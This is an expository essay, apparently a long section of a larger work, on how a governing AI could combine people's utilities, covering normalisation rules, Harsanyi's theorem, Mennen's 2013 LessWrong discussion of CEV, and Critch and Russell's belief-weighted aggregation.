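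Giving people equal influence is also different from measuring how much they gain. Equal influence may be what we want for rival moral theories, or for citizens who each claim one vote's worth of control. But it doesn't show that the scaled utilities of Ann, who needs surgery, and Bob, who cares about the bridge, measure how much each has at stake. *Intertheoretic utility comparison*, a forum post by a collaborator of MacAskill, Cotton-Barratt and Ord, describes their joint search for a principled rule and concedes that "in a certain sense, this work failed".

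Another weakness of variance normalisation is that its result depends on how we count the options. Suppose a civil servant splits P into two versions that differ only in their reference numbers. Neither Ann nor Bob cares about the difference, but there are now five policies. Ann's standard deviation rises to 0.47 and Bob's falls to 0.49. P now totals 2.11 and Q totals 2.25, so the AI switches to Q. Another forum post, *intertheoretic utility comparison examples*, lists indifference to such clones among its tests for scaling rules. Range normalisation passes because copying an option doesn't change anyone's highest or lowest utility.

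### An option nobody wants

Range normalisation is vulnerable to a different change, the addition of a policy nobody would choose. Suppose we add policy T, which is worth 0 to Ann and −1 to Bob. Both find S at least as good as T, and Bob finds S better. But Bob's utilities now run from −1 to 1, so the rule has to halve the differences between them.

| | Ann | Bob | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy P | 1 | 0.5 | 1.5 |
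| Policy Q | 0.1 | 1 | 1.1 |
| Policy R | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Policy S | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Policy T | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The AI switches from Q to P because the difference between them, which used to be Bob's whole range, is now only half of it. Variance normalisation already favoured P and now favours it by a wider margin. The alternative rule in *On relative egalitarianism*, which ranks policies by their lowest normalised utility, also switches from Q to P, because P's lowest value rises from 0 to 0.5 while Q's stays at 0.1.

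 Sprumont's paper of that name (2013) derives the rule from axioms of its own.

This gives people a reason to manipulate the agenda. Ann's allies can get P by proposing T, which they know nobody wants. Bob can counter them by lying about how much T would hurt him. If he falsely claims to find T no worse than S, his utilities run from 0 to 1 again and the AI returns to Q.

The same thing can happen without a new option. *Welfarist Control Design* (Hall, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) discusses systems that automatically share out resources such as road space and grid capacity. In its example, two users bear costs of 2 and 4 under option *x*, 4 and 2 under option *y*, and 3 each under option *z*. When each user's costs are divided by the range of those costs, *x* and *y* tie. If only the costs of *z* change, to 1 and 8, the total costs become 1.33 for *x* and 1.67 for *y*, so *x* wins. According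 to *Intertheoretic utility comparison*, every scaling rule that respects the Pareto principle has this sensitivity, and lets people gain by lying, unless it makes one person a dictator.

### The menu or everything possible

Peitler and Schlag explain the problem by dividing Arrow's condition into two. They call the options that are actually available the *menu*, and consider five requirements:

1. The AI's ranking obeys the axioms of expected utility theory.
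2. The AI satisfies strong Pareto.
3. If people swap preferences with one another, the AI's ranking stays the same.
4. People's preferences about options outside the menu make no difference.
5. Removing options from the menu does not change how the AI ranks the rest.

They prove that no rule satisfies all five. Policies P, Q and R show why. By the last two requirements, the AI's ranking of P and Q can depend only on what Ann and Bob think of those two. Ann prefers P and Bob prefers Q, so if the AI has no favourites among people or policies, it must rank them equally. Ann also prefers P to R, and Bob prefers R to P, so the AI must rank P and R equally too. It must therefore rank Q and R equally. But strong Pareto requires the AI to prefer Q to R, because Ann does and Bob is indifferent. This example assumes that the AI has no favourites among policies, but Peitler and Schlag's proof does not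 need that assumption.

Both escapes keep the first three requirements and weaken one of the others. They rely on *comparable* options. An option is comparable to a set of others if each person finds it exactly as good as some lottery over that set, and the lottery can differ from person to person. A policy worth 1 to both Ann and Bob would be comparable to P, Q, R and S, because Ann finds it as good as P and Bob finds it as good as R. T is not comparable to those four policies, because every lottery over them is better for Bob.

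The first escape weakens the fifth requirement. If an option is removed from the menu, the ranking of the others must stay the same only when the removed option is comparable to those that remain. With at least eight possible options for two people, and two more for each extra person, the only rule that still meets the requirements is range normalisation over the menu. Under this rule, the AI chooses Q when T is unavailable and P when T is available.

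The second escape weakens the fourth requirement instead. It lets people's preferences about an option outside the menu matter unless that option is comparable to the others. This leads to range normalisation over all possible options, available or not. If T is possible, Bob's scale always runs down to −1, and the AI chooses P whether or not T is on the menu.

The main step is the same in both proofs. Both consider one option for each person that is best for her and worst for everyone else. The AI has no reason to prefer any of these options to another, so it must be indifferent between them. On 0–1 scales, each option's score equals one person's weight, so all the weights are equal. P and R are options of this kind until T is added.

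Peitler and Schlag use an example by Pearce against the fourth requirement. Under option *x*, four children get 1,001 toys each and a fifth dies of a painful illness. Under option *y*, the four get 1,000 toys each and the fifth is cured. If these are the only two options on the menu, each of the first four children has a utility of 1 for *x* and 0 for *y*, and the fifth has the reverse, so *x* wins by 4 to 1. If the scale also includes possible outcomes in which the other children die, losing one toy lowers each child's utility much less. If it lowers it by 0.001, *x* has a total of 4 and *y* has nearly 5.

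This is a serious objection to the first escape, because scaling by the menu satisfies the requirement that the example was meant to discredit. With only two options, scaling by the menu always amounts to a majority vote. Peitler and Schlag recommend it for bargaining, where the parties can reasonably ignore deals that someone would never accept, and when there is no information about other options. For government policy, they recommend scaling by all possible options.

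Majority votes can also lead to cycles. Suppose three residents are choosing a month for a festival. The first prefers May to June and June to July, the second prefers June to July and July to May, and the third prefers July to May and May to June. An AI that scales by the menu chooses May over June, June over July and July over May, each time by two votes to one. MacAskill and colleagues call rules that rescale for each decision *narrow*, and prove that every narrow rule of the kind they study can produce such cycles. An AI that governs for years and decides many questions in pairs would be especially prone to them.

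### When the AI can imagine the worst

Scaling by all possible options works best when the best and worst possible outcomes are clear. Peitler and Schlag's example is a monopolist that can charge students and adults different prices. The best possible price for a buyer is the cost of production, here zero, and the worst is one so high that she buys nothing. If the firm charges students $20 and adults $35, each group gets 25% of its maximum benefit. If the law requires a single price, the firm charges everyone $30, which gives students about 6% and adults about 33%.

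Buyers' total benefit in money is $82,500 with the single price and $71,250 with separate prices. With equal numbers of students and adults, the range-normalised total is higher with separate prices, because under the single price students lose a larger share of their possible benefit than adults gain. The single price gives the higher range-normalised total only if fewer than about 29% of buyers are students.

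An AI sovereign would have no such limits, and its possible options would include famine, torture and forms of happiness that no human has experienced. Suppose the difference between policies R and P is worth one unit each to Ann and Bob on their original scales. Ann's best and worst possible outcomes are 100 units apart, and Bob's are 10,000 units apart because he has an extreme dread of one fate. Dividing each person's utilities by their range gives Bob a hundredth of Ann's weight. P scores 0.01 and Q scores 0.0011, so the AI chooses P.

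Ann would accept a one-percentage-point higher risk of getting her worst outcome instead of her best to get the policy she wants, but Bob would accept only a hundredth of that increase. Under range normalisation, this means that Bob cares less about the policy. It could equally mean that he cares as much as Ann about everyday life and more about avoiding his worst outcome.

The weights would also depend on guesswork, because most people have no settled preferences about outcomes they have never thought of, and the AI would have to predict them. If it later imagined something that Bob would find twice as bad, his influence on every ordinary decision would fall again, although neither he nor the available policies had changed. If the AI could always imagine something worse for him, his utilities would have no lower limit and the rule would not define a scale. Peitler and Schlag avoid this case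 by assuming that everyone has a best and a worst possible option.

MacAskill and colleagues reject scaling by every conceivable option, partly because an option's value may depend on what else is available. In their *broad* version of a rule, the decision maker considers all the menus it might face and averages the range or variance of each person's utilities over them, weighting each menu by its prior probability so that far-fetched menus count for less. It then rescales the utilities to make that average the same for everyone.

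This helps range normalisation more than variance normalisation. Suppose the AI nearly always faces the menu of P, Q, R and S, but assigns a one-in-a-million chance to facing a menu of four policies, one with a utility of −10,000 for Bob and the others with 0. Bob's expected range rises only from 1 to about 1.01. His expected variance rises from 0.25 to about 19, because variance squares distances from the mean, so under variance normalisation his weight in ordinary decisions falls to about a ninth of what it was. The rules based on the median and on average differences are slightly more stable than the broad range rule. Variance normalisation, which MacAskill and colleagues prefer, is therefore the most sensitive of these four rules to remote catastrophes.

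### A unit that everyone registers equally

In 1957 Duncan Luce and Howard Raiffa complained that there seems to be no "outside thing" that two people could both measure to compare their units of utility. Caradonna and Raines (2026) propose one in *Interpersonally Comparable Utility*. The simplest case is an economy in which an extra pound adds the same amount to a person's utility whatever else she has. We can then use extra pounds as a common unit for everyone's utility.

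They generalise this to any transfer that changes outcomes by an adjustable amount, provided that a change of 2 followed by a change of 3 is the same as a change of 5. The transfer is a common unit if, for every person with utility *u*, every outcome *x* and every possible amount *t*,

*u*(*x* changed by *t*) = *u*(*x*) + *t*.

Caradonna and Raines call people's utilities comparable when such a unit exists. They claim only that a planner can consistently treat the utilities as amounts of the same thing, not that the numbers measure what people feel. They also prove that a planner who uses these comparisons, and otherwise satisfies strong Pareto, anonymity and a version of Arrow's independence condition, must add up the utilities.

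The town plot example shows how this fixes the weights. If we move ten percentage points of probability to the library, taking a suitable share from the park and the rest from the car park, Ann and Bob both benefit. We can then define a unit by declaring their gains equal.

| Share taken from the park | Ann's gain | Bob's gain | Bob's weight ÷ Ann's | The AI builds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.02 | 0.01 | 2 | The car park |
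| 55% | 0.015 | 0.015 | 1 | The library |
| 65% | 0.005 | 0.025 | 0.2 | The park |

All three transfers benefit both residents, and each leads to a different building. Relative utilitarianism corresponds to the second, but there is no obvious reason to think a 55% share is the right one. As the share rises from just above 40% to just below 70%, Bob's relative weight falls from an arbitrarily large number almost to zero. So every pair of positive weights that Harsanyi's theorem allows corresponds to some common unit.

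Sometimes there is no common unit. If Bob's preferences were the exact reverse of Ann's, any change that helped one would hurt the other, so no transfer could raise both utilities by the same amount. This is awkward for a governing AI, because it most needs a way to compare people's gains when they disagree completely.

### Three units and the Nash product

Caradonna and Raines show that several well-known rules differ only in their choice of unit. They demonstrate this with lotteries over sums of money, where everyone agrees that more is better. Suppose the town will receive £0, £50,000 or £100,000. On scales from 0 to 1, £50,000 has a utility of 0.9 for Ann, who is cautious, and 0.2 for Bob, who is not.

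One kind of unit is a shift of a fixed amount of probability from some sums of money to others. Using this unit gives a weighted sum of vNM utilities, as in Harsanyi's theorem, with weights that depend on which sums are involved. If the shift is from £0 to £100,000, the lowest and highest sums, it adds the same amount to everyone's utility on a 0–1 scale, and the result is relative utilitarianism.

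Another kind of unit multiplies the probability of every sum except £0 by the same factor. Because £0 has a utility of 0, this multiplies each person's expected utility by that factor and so adds the same amount to its logarithm. The planner therefore adds up these logarithms, which ranks lotteries in the same order as multiplying the expected utilities together. That measure of welfare is called the *Nash product*, after the mathematician John Nash.

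The choice of unit can make a large difference to what the AI chooses. Suppose it has to choose between a nearly certain £50,000 and a gamble on £100,000 or nothing. The last column gives the chance of winning above which it prefers the gamble.

| Transfer that defines the unit | What the AI maximises | Chance needed |
|---|---|---|
| Probability from £0 to £50,000 | Ann's utility ÷ 0.9 + Bob's ÷ 0.2 | 33% |
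| Same factor for all sums above £0 | Ann's utility × Bob's | 42% |
| Probability from £0 to £100,000 | Ann's utility + Bob's | 55% |
| Probability from £50,000 to £100,000 | Ann's utility ÷ 0.1 + Bob's ÷ 0.8 | 82% |

Caradonna and Raines prove that, for a sufficiently diverse population, these two kinds of unit and their combinations are the only possible ones. This partly answers Weymark's complaint that any numbers in the right order represent a person's preferences equally well. The squares of people's expected utilities, for example, would have no common unit. But the proof gives no reason to prefer one unit in this family over another, and Caradonna and Raines say the choice needs further economic or normative considerations.

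The Nash product ranks outcomes the same way whatever units the original utilities are in, so it might seem to avoid the choice of a common scale. Multiplying all of Bob's utilities by 10 multiplies every product by 10 and leaves the order unchanged. Shilov, Nax and Bolognani (2026), in *Invariant Price of Anarchy and Multiplicative Smoothness*, recommend it for this reason when nothing justifies comparing people's units. In their example, tripling one player's utilities in a game does not change how anyone plays, but the ratio of the best possible total to the total the players actually reach rises from 1.5 to 1.625. The same ratio for products stays at 2.25.

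But the Nash product multiplies people's gains over a baseline outcome, and the choice of baseline can change the result. If the baseline is S, P scores 0, because Bob gains nothing from it, and Q scores 0.1, so the AI chooses Q. If the baseline is T, P scores 1 × 1 = 1 and Q scores 0.1 × 2 = 0.2, so the AI chooses P. Designers who use the Nash product don't have to choose units, but they do have to decide what each person is entitled to if nothing is done for her.

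The product also conflicts with Harsanyi's second premise. With S as the baseline, P and R both score 0, but a coin toss between them gives Ann and Bob an expected gain of 0.5 each and scores 0.25. An AI that ranks options by the product therefore prefers the toss, as Diamond did, and violates expected utility theory. Peitler and Schlag prove that Nash's solution to bargaining problems, which maximises this product, can't come from a ranking that obeys the theory. Caradonna and Raines can include the product because their planner doesn't have to obey the theory.

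Caradonna and Raines give an example in which money, the unit most governments would use, is misleading. Three households have incomes of 1, 1 and 2, and spend 20%, 50% and 80% of them on the first of two goods. A government can raise the same small amount of revenue by taxing either good. A standard method converts each household's utility into the income it would need at fixed reference prices. By that measure, taxing the first good costs the households 1.55 in total and taxing the second costs 1.31, so the government should tax the second. But these converted utilities have no common unit. Caradonna and Raines instead measure utility in equal percentage increases in everything a household consumes. The losses then become 0.65 and 0.88, which favours taxing the first good. On that scale, a 1% rise in consumption counts the same for the richest household as for one with half its income,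 and someone has to decide whether that is fair.

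## The theorem applied to a Friendly AI, 2013

Mennen wrote *Harsanyi’s Social Aggregation Theorem and what it means for CEV* for LessWrong, an online forum about rationality and AI. Its members were discussing how to build a *Friendly AI*, Yudkowsky's name for a powerful AI with goals that are good for humanity. His proposal, coherent extrapolated volition (CEV), still needed a way to combine people's wishes. In another thread that spring, *A Difficulty in the Concept of CEV* (2013), the commenter Qiaochu Yuan suggested that Harsanyi's theorem was more relevant than Arrow's.

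According to Mennen, the obvious method is to agree on a normalisation and add up the results. Many people dislike this because the AI might give everything to a *utility monster*, a being imagined by the philosopher Robert Nozick that gains far more utility from resources than anyone else. Mennen told these people that they had "better learn to like it", because under any other rule the AI can make a choice that is bad for every member of the population.

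### Three axioms and a small improvement

The argument has three axioms:

1. Every person and the AI obey expected utility theory.
2. If everyone prefers one option to another, so does the AI.
3. There is at least one pair of options such that everyone prefers the first to the second.

Harsanyi had assumed Pareto indifference instead of the last two axioms, but Mennen derives it from them. Suppose everyone is indifferent between A and B. By axiom 3, there are options C and D such that everyone prefers C to D. One lottery yields C with a small probability *p* and A otherwise, and a second yields D with probability *p* and B otherwise. Everyone prefers the first, so the AI must too, however small *p* is. But if the AI preferred B to A, the continuity axiom would make it prefer the second lottery once *p* was small enough. So the AI cannot prefer B to A, and by the same argument it cannot prefer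 A to B.

Suppose the AI wants to keep a remote island free of rats, although no person cares. It values this at 1 and a new clinic, which everyone wants, at 10. If we offer to raise the chance of the clinic by five percentage points on condition that the rats stay, the AI gains 0.5 and loses 1, so it refuses against everyone's wishes. If it valued a rat-free island at only 0.01, it would still refuse an extra 0.05 percentage points. Mennen concedes that a preference that only breaks ties would do no harm. But an AI with such a preference would never give up any chance of a benefit to people, however small, for the sake of the island, so the preference could not appear in its utility function.

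Axiom 2 has to apply to lotteries as well as to certain outcomes. One commenter missed this and proposed a counterexample with four outcomes.

| | Outcome 1 | Outcome 2 | Outcome 3 | Outcome 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Bob | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Charlie | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| The AI | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

All three people strictly agree on the order of only two outcomes, the first and the last, and the AI ranks them the same way. But Mennen replied that all three also prefer an even chance of outcome 2 or outcome 3 to outcome 1, while the AI is indifferent. The AI's utility here is Ann's plus Bob's minus Charlie's, so it is still a weighted sum, but with a negative weight for Charlie.

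Mennen thinks that axiom 3 is almost always true. Mennen remarks that even terrorists care a little about something other than the opposite of what their victims care about. In support of axiom 1, Mennen says only that theorists widely agree that a rational agent must obey expected utility theory.

### Rejecting a premise

The first commenter in the thread objected to the post's tone. The commenter argued that if someone dislikes a theorem's conclusion, the right response is to ask which premise they reject, and that mathematics alone can't show that they should accept every premise. Mennen agreed and edited the post. The commenter also pointed out an unstated premise, that the population and its preferences are fixed, and Mennen then stated it explicitly.

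Another commenter asked how likely the unanimously bad choice was and how much people would lose by it. The theorem proves only that such a choice exists, so an AI might never face it. Suppose the AI that adds the square roots of people's utilities has to choose between tossing a coin for a benefit worth 1 and a policy that gives Ann and Bob the same smaller utility for certain. It overrules them only if that utility is between 0.25 and 0.5, and at worst each of them loses half of the 0.5 they would have expected from the toss. Someone who cares strongly about equality might accept that.

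In a reply defending the post, a designer notices the problem and adds an exception, so that the AI chooses the option that is best for everyone whenever there is one. According to the reply, the new AI seems better than the original but no longer obeys expected utility theory, and if an irrational AI is better than the original, the original must be quite bad. This argument works only for people who think that violating the theory is a serious defect, and an egalitarian could simply keep the exception.

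Another reply in the thread tries to avoid requiring the AI to obey the theory. Suppose Ann's utilities for outcomes A, B and C are 0, 1 and 4, and Bob's are 4, 1 and 0. The AI is equally likely to face a choice between A and B or a choice between B and C. If it maximises the lower utility, it picks B in both cases, and Ann and Bob each expect 1. If it maximises the sum, it picks A in the first case and C in the second, and they each expect 2. Before they know which choice the AI will face, both would therefore prefer the AI that maximises the sum.

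This is a better argument than the appeal to consensus, because it starts from what Ann and Bob want. But it works only against an AI that judges each decision separately. An AI that chose its whole plan at the start, and maximised the lower of the two *expected* utilities, would also plan to pick A and then C. The argument also relies on ex ante Pareto, applied to plans instead of single choices, so it won't persuade critics who reject that principle.

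### Equality and caution

Mennen argues that equality is good only because people are averse to risk, and that their utilities already account for this aversion. Suppose an AI has $100,000 to divide between Ann and Bob, and each person's utility is the square root of their share of the money. An equal split gives a total utility of 1.41, while giving everything to one of them gives 1. The AI therefore splits the money equally because it is maximizing total utility, not because it values equality.

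The argument fails if Ann is more cautious than Bob. Suppose Ann's utility is still the square root of her share, but Bob's is equal to his share. Both scales run from 0 to 1, so range normalisation gives the two people equal weights. The AI now maximises total utility by giving Ann $25,000 and Bob $75,000, for a total of 1.25, compared with 1.21 for an equal split. Ann's caution has cost her half the money she would have received under the equal split. People's aversion to risk can therefore lead the AI away from equality, so anyone who cares about how the gains are shared needs another reason for the AI to divide them fairly. The theorem shows that acting on this concern requires some sacrifice, but it doesn't show that the sacrifice is too great.

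Ann and Bob may also care about equality themselves, in which case the AI counts it as part of their utilities. One exchange in the comments shows a complication. An egoist's utility is simply his own well-being, while an altruist's is the average of his and hers. Adding the two gives

egoist's well-being + ½ (egoist's well-being + altruist's well-being),

so his well-being counts three times as much as hers. A larger weight for the altruist reduces the imbalance but never removes it, because his well-being is always part of both utilities. The exchange also mentions a "maltruist", whose utility is half of her own well-being minus half of the egoist's. The same addition then leaves half of each person's well-being in the total. With equal weights, the spiteful woman counts as much as the egoist, and the kind one counts a third as much.

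### The weights again

Mennen later answered the utility monster problem differently, by multiplying the monster's utility by a small number. With a weight of one thousandth, the AI takes one unit of utility from other people only if the monster gains more than 1,000 units. The AI would still take a million units for a gain of more than a billion, unless the normalisation also limits how much utility anyone can have.

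This solves the utility monster problem but undermines the opening of the post. If the designer can choose a weight that keeps resources from the monster, people who object to giving it resources don't have to change their minds. The theorem also gives them no reason to accept any particular normalisation. Mennen acknowledges in the comments that there is no objective way to define an unbiased normalisation, and that people who want more than an equal share could insist on one that favours them.

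It is also unclear how much the theorem helps a designer decide what to build. One commenter asked about parliamentary models, in which delegates for different people or moral theories bargain over each decision. According to one answer, any Pareto-optimal choice the parliament makes also maximises some weighted sum, but the parliament need not calculate it. Similarly, every program that outputs a whole number above 1 outputs a product of primes, but few such programs multiply primes. A parliament also has the practical advantage of needing only the delegates' decisions, not their numerical utilities. But if the weights that fit its decisions change from one vote to the next, the parliament as a whole violates axiom 1.

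### Paperclips and staples

The most serious objection in the thread concerns what people could get without the AI. The case behind it comes from a mailing list message that predates Mennen's post, *Bayesian rationality vs. voluntary mergers* (Dai, 2008). Dai imagined two AIs that are considering whether to merge. The first wants to turn the universe into paperclips and the second into staples. Each gets a utility of 1 if at least 60% of the universe becomes its favourite item and 0 otherwise. If the merged AI maximises the sum of their utilities, it will pursue whichever goal is more likely to succeed, even if the difference is tiny. The AI with the less promising goal can work this out beforehand, so it will refuse to merge.

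A comment on Mennen's post applies the case to a Friendly AI. The threshold is now 90%, and each side has a 30% chance of winning if they fight. The comment's question is what happens if the AI must also leave nobody worse off, in expected utility, than they would be without it.

| | Paperclip side | Staple side | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| They fight | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.6 |
| AI makes paperclips | 1 | 0 | 1 |
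| AI makes staples | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| AI tosses a coin | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |

If either outcome is guaranteed, one side gets 0, when it could have had 0.3 by fighting. The AI can satisfy both sides only by giving the paperclip side a chance between 30% and 70%. It must therefore prefer something like a coin toss to either guaranteed outcome, which violates the independence axiom. Diamond also wanted a coin toss, because it was fair, but here each side only has to know what it could get by refusing and need not care about fairness.

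Changing the weights does not help, because a weighted sum never ranks a coin toss above both of its results. The difficulty comes from the shape of the *Pareto frontier*, the set of expected utilities where neither side can gain unless the other loses. Here the frontier is a straight line from (1, 0) to (0, 1). Maximizing a weighted sum can single out either end of this line, but no point in between. If each side's utility were the square root of its share of the universe, the frontier would curve outwards. An AI with equal weights would then divide the universe in half, giving each side a utility of 0.71.

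The objection therefore matters most for all-or-nothing goals. One commenter doubted that people would still have such goals after enough time to reflect and learn. But two nations can claim the same holy city, and each may think half of it is worth little.

Money could sometimes solve the problem. *The Geometric Importance of Side Payments* calls "maximize total utility" a type error if taken literally, but explains that people with something to trade can maximise an economic surplus and split it. Suppose a disputed site is worth £10 million to Ann and £8 million to Bob, and each has a 30% chance of winning it in a fight. Fighting is then worth £3 million to Ann and £2.4 million to Bob. Giving the site to Ann creates a surplus of £4.6 million over fighting, and if she pays Bob £4.7 million, each gains £2.3 million without having to toss a coin. But this method treats a pound as worth the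 same to both of them, and it can't help two parties who want nothing except paperclips and staples.

Dai concluded that AIs that represent groups need not obey standard decision theory, and that we need a broader definition of rationality for them. *On The Independence Axiom*, another forum post, disputes the same premise. Defenders of expected utility theory often argue that anyone who violates it can become a "money pump", losing money through a series of trades that each seem acceptable. The post describes independence as the most contestable of the four axioms, and compares the theory to Euclid's geometry, which describes the physical universe less well than a later geometry does. The comparison shows that an axiom can seem obvious and still be optional, but the paperclip case is better evidence, because two agents who each obey every axiom have a good reason to build a third agent that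 doesn't.

### Tossing the coin first

The AI might still satisfy the axioms if its utility function depended on a coin toss, a suggestion that a commenter attributes to Yudkowsky. The two sides would toss the coin before switching the AI on, and the result would decide whether they built a paperclip maximiser or a staple maximiser. Each side would have an expected utility of 0.5, which is better than fighting, and the finished AI would obey expected utility theory. Another participant argues more generally that if the parties can agree on any point on the Pareto frontier, they can reach it by a procedure, with coin tosses if necessary, that always produces an AI that satisfies the axioms.

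The commenter who raised the objection accepted that this works technically but found it unsatisfying, because the two sides have to choose the lottery themselves and the AI they build doesn't represent what they jointly want. The commenter argued that if people can carry out their preferences only by choosing an AI at random, their preferences are not those of an expected utility maximiser. The respondent asked what "joint preferences" meant and whether anyone had defined them.

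That question seems right to me as far as the agreement goes, since two enemies can sign a treaty without sharing a ranking of anything. But the AI will go on making decisions after the toss. A pure paperclip maximiser would not help the staple side, even when helping would not reduce the number of paperclips. The parties could avoid this by tossing a coin to decide which side gets a weight of, say, 0.999 and which gets 0.001. The loser would then still get whatever the winner does not mind giving up, but one toss would settle every later conflict in favour of the same side.

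The losing side would also have a reason to go back on the agreement. Before the toss, the staple side expects 0.5. If it loses the toss, it expects 0, but fighting would again give it a 30% chance of winning. The remedy works only if the parties give up their power to fight before they see the result.

### Benefactor or agreement

Some commenters thought that the requirement to leave nobody worse off was wrong. One gave the example of a kidnapper who gets much of his utility from keeping a slave. Freeing the slave would make the kidnapper worse off, so an AI that obeyed the requirement would have to compensate him or leave her in captivity. A defender of the weighted sum expected that a Friendly AI would in practice leave nobody worse off, but did not want to require this, because the AI's behaviour would then depend too much on the status quo.

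The answer was that the AI might have to be the result of a bargain. People who expect to lose from an AI project have a reason to shut it down, so its builders need to offer them at least what they would have without the AI. The requirement could be limited to people with the power to stop the project, but even then, the commenter argued, the builders could not decide entirely on their own whom the AI makes worse off.

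Harsanyi's premises do not rule out an agreement that leaves someone worse off than no agreement would. In a discussion on the Effective Altruism Forum, Treutlein pointed out that maximising a weighted sum may have this result, depending on how the utilities are scaled. The defender of the weighted sum replied that people could still accept an AI that would harm some of them, provided that nobody could predict who. For example, two sides with different goals might accept an AI that favours whichever goal takes fewer resources to achieve, if each side thinks its own goal has an even chance of being favoured. According to the next reply, the outcome would have to be unpredictable even to people who knew every detail of the AI's design. Otherwise each side would have a reason to study the design and, if it found that it was going to lose, to try to shut the project down.

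An impartial benefactor and a negotiated AI can therefore treat the same people very differently. Suppose the paperclip side has a 55% chance of winning a fight and the staple side has 5%. A benefactor who cares equally about both might toss a fair coin, but the paperclip side would refuse, because it has a better chance if it fights. An agreement has to give the paperclip side a chance between 55% and 95%. Someone with no power, such as a young child, could expect nothing from fighting, so an agreement that only has to leave her no worse off can give her nothing. If the designers want the AI to protect her anyway, they have to give her a weight she could not have won by bargaining, and persuade the stronger parties not to stop them.

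## Citizens who disagree about facts: the result of 2017

Harsanyi's theorem deals with lotteries that have stated probabilities, so it assumes that everyone agrees how likely each outcome is. This is reasonable for a coin toss, but people disagree about the odds of the risks governments mostly face, such as wars and financial crises. Gilboa, Samet and Schmeidler remark in *Utilitarian Aggregation of Beliefs and Tastes* (2004) that everyone wants peace and prosperity but people disagree widely about how to achieve them.

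The statistician Leonard Savage published the standard theory for such cases in 1954. In it, people choose among *acts*, which specify what will happen in each possible state of the world. Savage proved that anyone whose preferences over acts obey his axioms behaves as if she assigned a utility to each outcome and a probability to each state, and maximised expected utility. Two rational people may assign different probabilities to the same state.

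### Different beliefs and different tastes

*The Impossibility of Bayesian Group Decision Making with Separate Aggregation* (Hylland and Zeckhauser, 1979) considers a group that forms its beliefs from its members' beliefs and its values from their values, then maximises expected utility. It proves that if the group also respects unanimous beliefs and always makes Pareto-optimal choices, it must take its beliefs from a single member. *Consistent Bayesian Aggregation* (Mongin, 1995) studies one fixed set of preferences, as Harsanyi had. Under some technical conditions, an AI that obeys Savage's axioms and ex ante Pareto must copy one person's probabilities or one person's utilities. Under strong Pareto, no such AI is possible.

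The town plot shows why. Suppose the town will build at the end of the year. Ann is 90% sure that a certain volcano in Iceland will erupt before then, and Bob is 90% sure that it won't. The eruption doesn't affect how much either of them likes any building. One plan is to build the park if the volcano erupts and the car park if it doesn't. Ann and Bob each expect a utility of 0.9 from this plan and only 0.1 from the reverse plan, so ex ante Pareto requires the AI to prefer the first. But an AI that adds their utilities with equal weights considers the park and the car park equally good, so it is indifferent between the plans, however likely it thinks the eruption is.

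To respect all unanimous preferences of this kind, the AI has to calculate Ann's expected utility with her probabilities and Bob's with his, and then maximise a weighted sum of the two. The table shows how much this sum changes if the AI builds the park or the library instead of the car park.

| Ann's weight : Bob's weight | Park, eruption | Park, no eruption | Library, eruption | Library, no eruption |
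|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 : 1 | 0.8 | −0.8 | 0.59 | −0.29 |
| 20 : 1 | 17.9 | 1.1 | 12.56 | 1.04 |
| 1 : 0 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.63 | 0.07 |

An AI that obeys Savage's axioms has one utility for each building and one probability for the eruption. The gain from a building if the volcano erupts, divided by the gain if it doesn't, must therefore equal the AI's odds of an eruption, so this ratio must be the same for both buildings. With equal weights, the AI prefers the park after an eruption and the car park otherwise, so the ratio is negative. With weights of 20 to 1, the ratio is 16.3 for the park and 12.1 for the library. The two ratios are equal only when one person's weight is zero. In the last row, both are 9, which is Ann's odds, and the AI also has Ann's utilities. Strong Pareto excludes this AI too, because it requires both weights to be positive.

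The conflict disappears if Ann and Bob have the same beliefs, which is Harsanyi's case. It also disappears if they have the same tastes, because the AI can then average their probabilities. The working paper *Consistent Bayesian Aggregation* (1993) notes that other exceptions may exist when some people's beliefs or tastes are combinations of other people's. Suppose two more residents arrive, Cara with Ann's tastes and Bob's beliefs, and Dan with Bob's tastes and Ann's beliefs. An AI can now add up all four people's utilities, treat the eruption as 50% likely and satisfy strong Pareto. The plan to bet on the volcano no longer has unanimous support, because Cara and Dan each expect only 0.1 from it.

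### The cake

Since the two requirements conflict, a designer has to weaken one. Critch and Russell kept the Pareto principle and worked out how an AI that follows it must behave as it learns about the world. In their example, Alice and Bob own a robot that will divide a cake between them. Each gets a utility of 30 from the whole cake, 20 from half and 0 from none. Neither cares about its colour, but Alice is 90% sure the cake will be red and Bob is 90% sure it will be green. The robot will see the cake before dividing it.

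Splitting the cake gives each of them 20. Suppose the robot instead gives the whole cake to Alice if it is red and to Bob if it is green. Alice expects 0.9 × 30 = 27 from this policy, and so does Bob, so both prefer it to the split before anyone sees the cake.

A robot that looks at the cake and then maximises a weighted sum with fixed weights can't follow this policy. Let Alice's weight be *r* and Bob's 1 − *r*. Giving Alice the cake scores 30*r*, giving it to Bob scores 30(1 − *r*) and splitting it scores 20. Whatever the colour, Bob gets the whole cake if *r* is below 1/3, they share it if *r* is between 1/3 and 2/3, and Alice gets it all if *r* is above 2/3. At exactly 1/3 the robot is indifferent between giving the cake to Bob and splitting it, so it could use the colour to break the tie, but Alice would never get more than half.

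The bet does maximise a weighted sum if the robot chooses its whole policy in advance and uses each person's own beliefs to calculate that person's expected utility. Critch and Russell prove that a policy is Pareto-optimal exactly when it maximises such a sum for some weights that are not negative. Their main theorem describes what the robot then does at each later step. If *o* is everything it has observed so far, it chooses the action *a* that maximises

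*w*₁ × *P*₁(*o*) × *E*₁(*a*) + *w*₂ × *P*₂(*o*) × *E*₂(*a*).

Here *w*₁ is Alice's starting weight, *P*₁(*o*) is the probability she initially assigned to the observations *o*, and *E*₁(*a*) is the utility she would expect from action *a* after learning *o*. The second term contains the same quantities for Bob. The robot therefore multiplies each person's starting weight by the probability they initially assigned to those observations.

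If the weights start out equal and the cake is red, they change as follows:

| | Alice | Bob |
|---|---|---|
| Starting weight | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Probability given to a red cake | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| Product | 0.45 | 0.05 |
| New weight, rescaled to add up to 1 | 0.9 | 0.1 |

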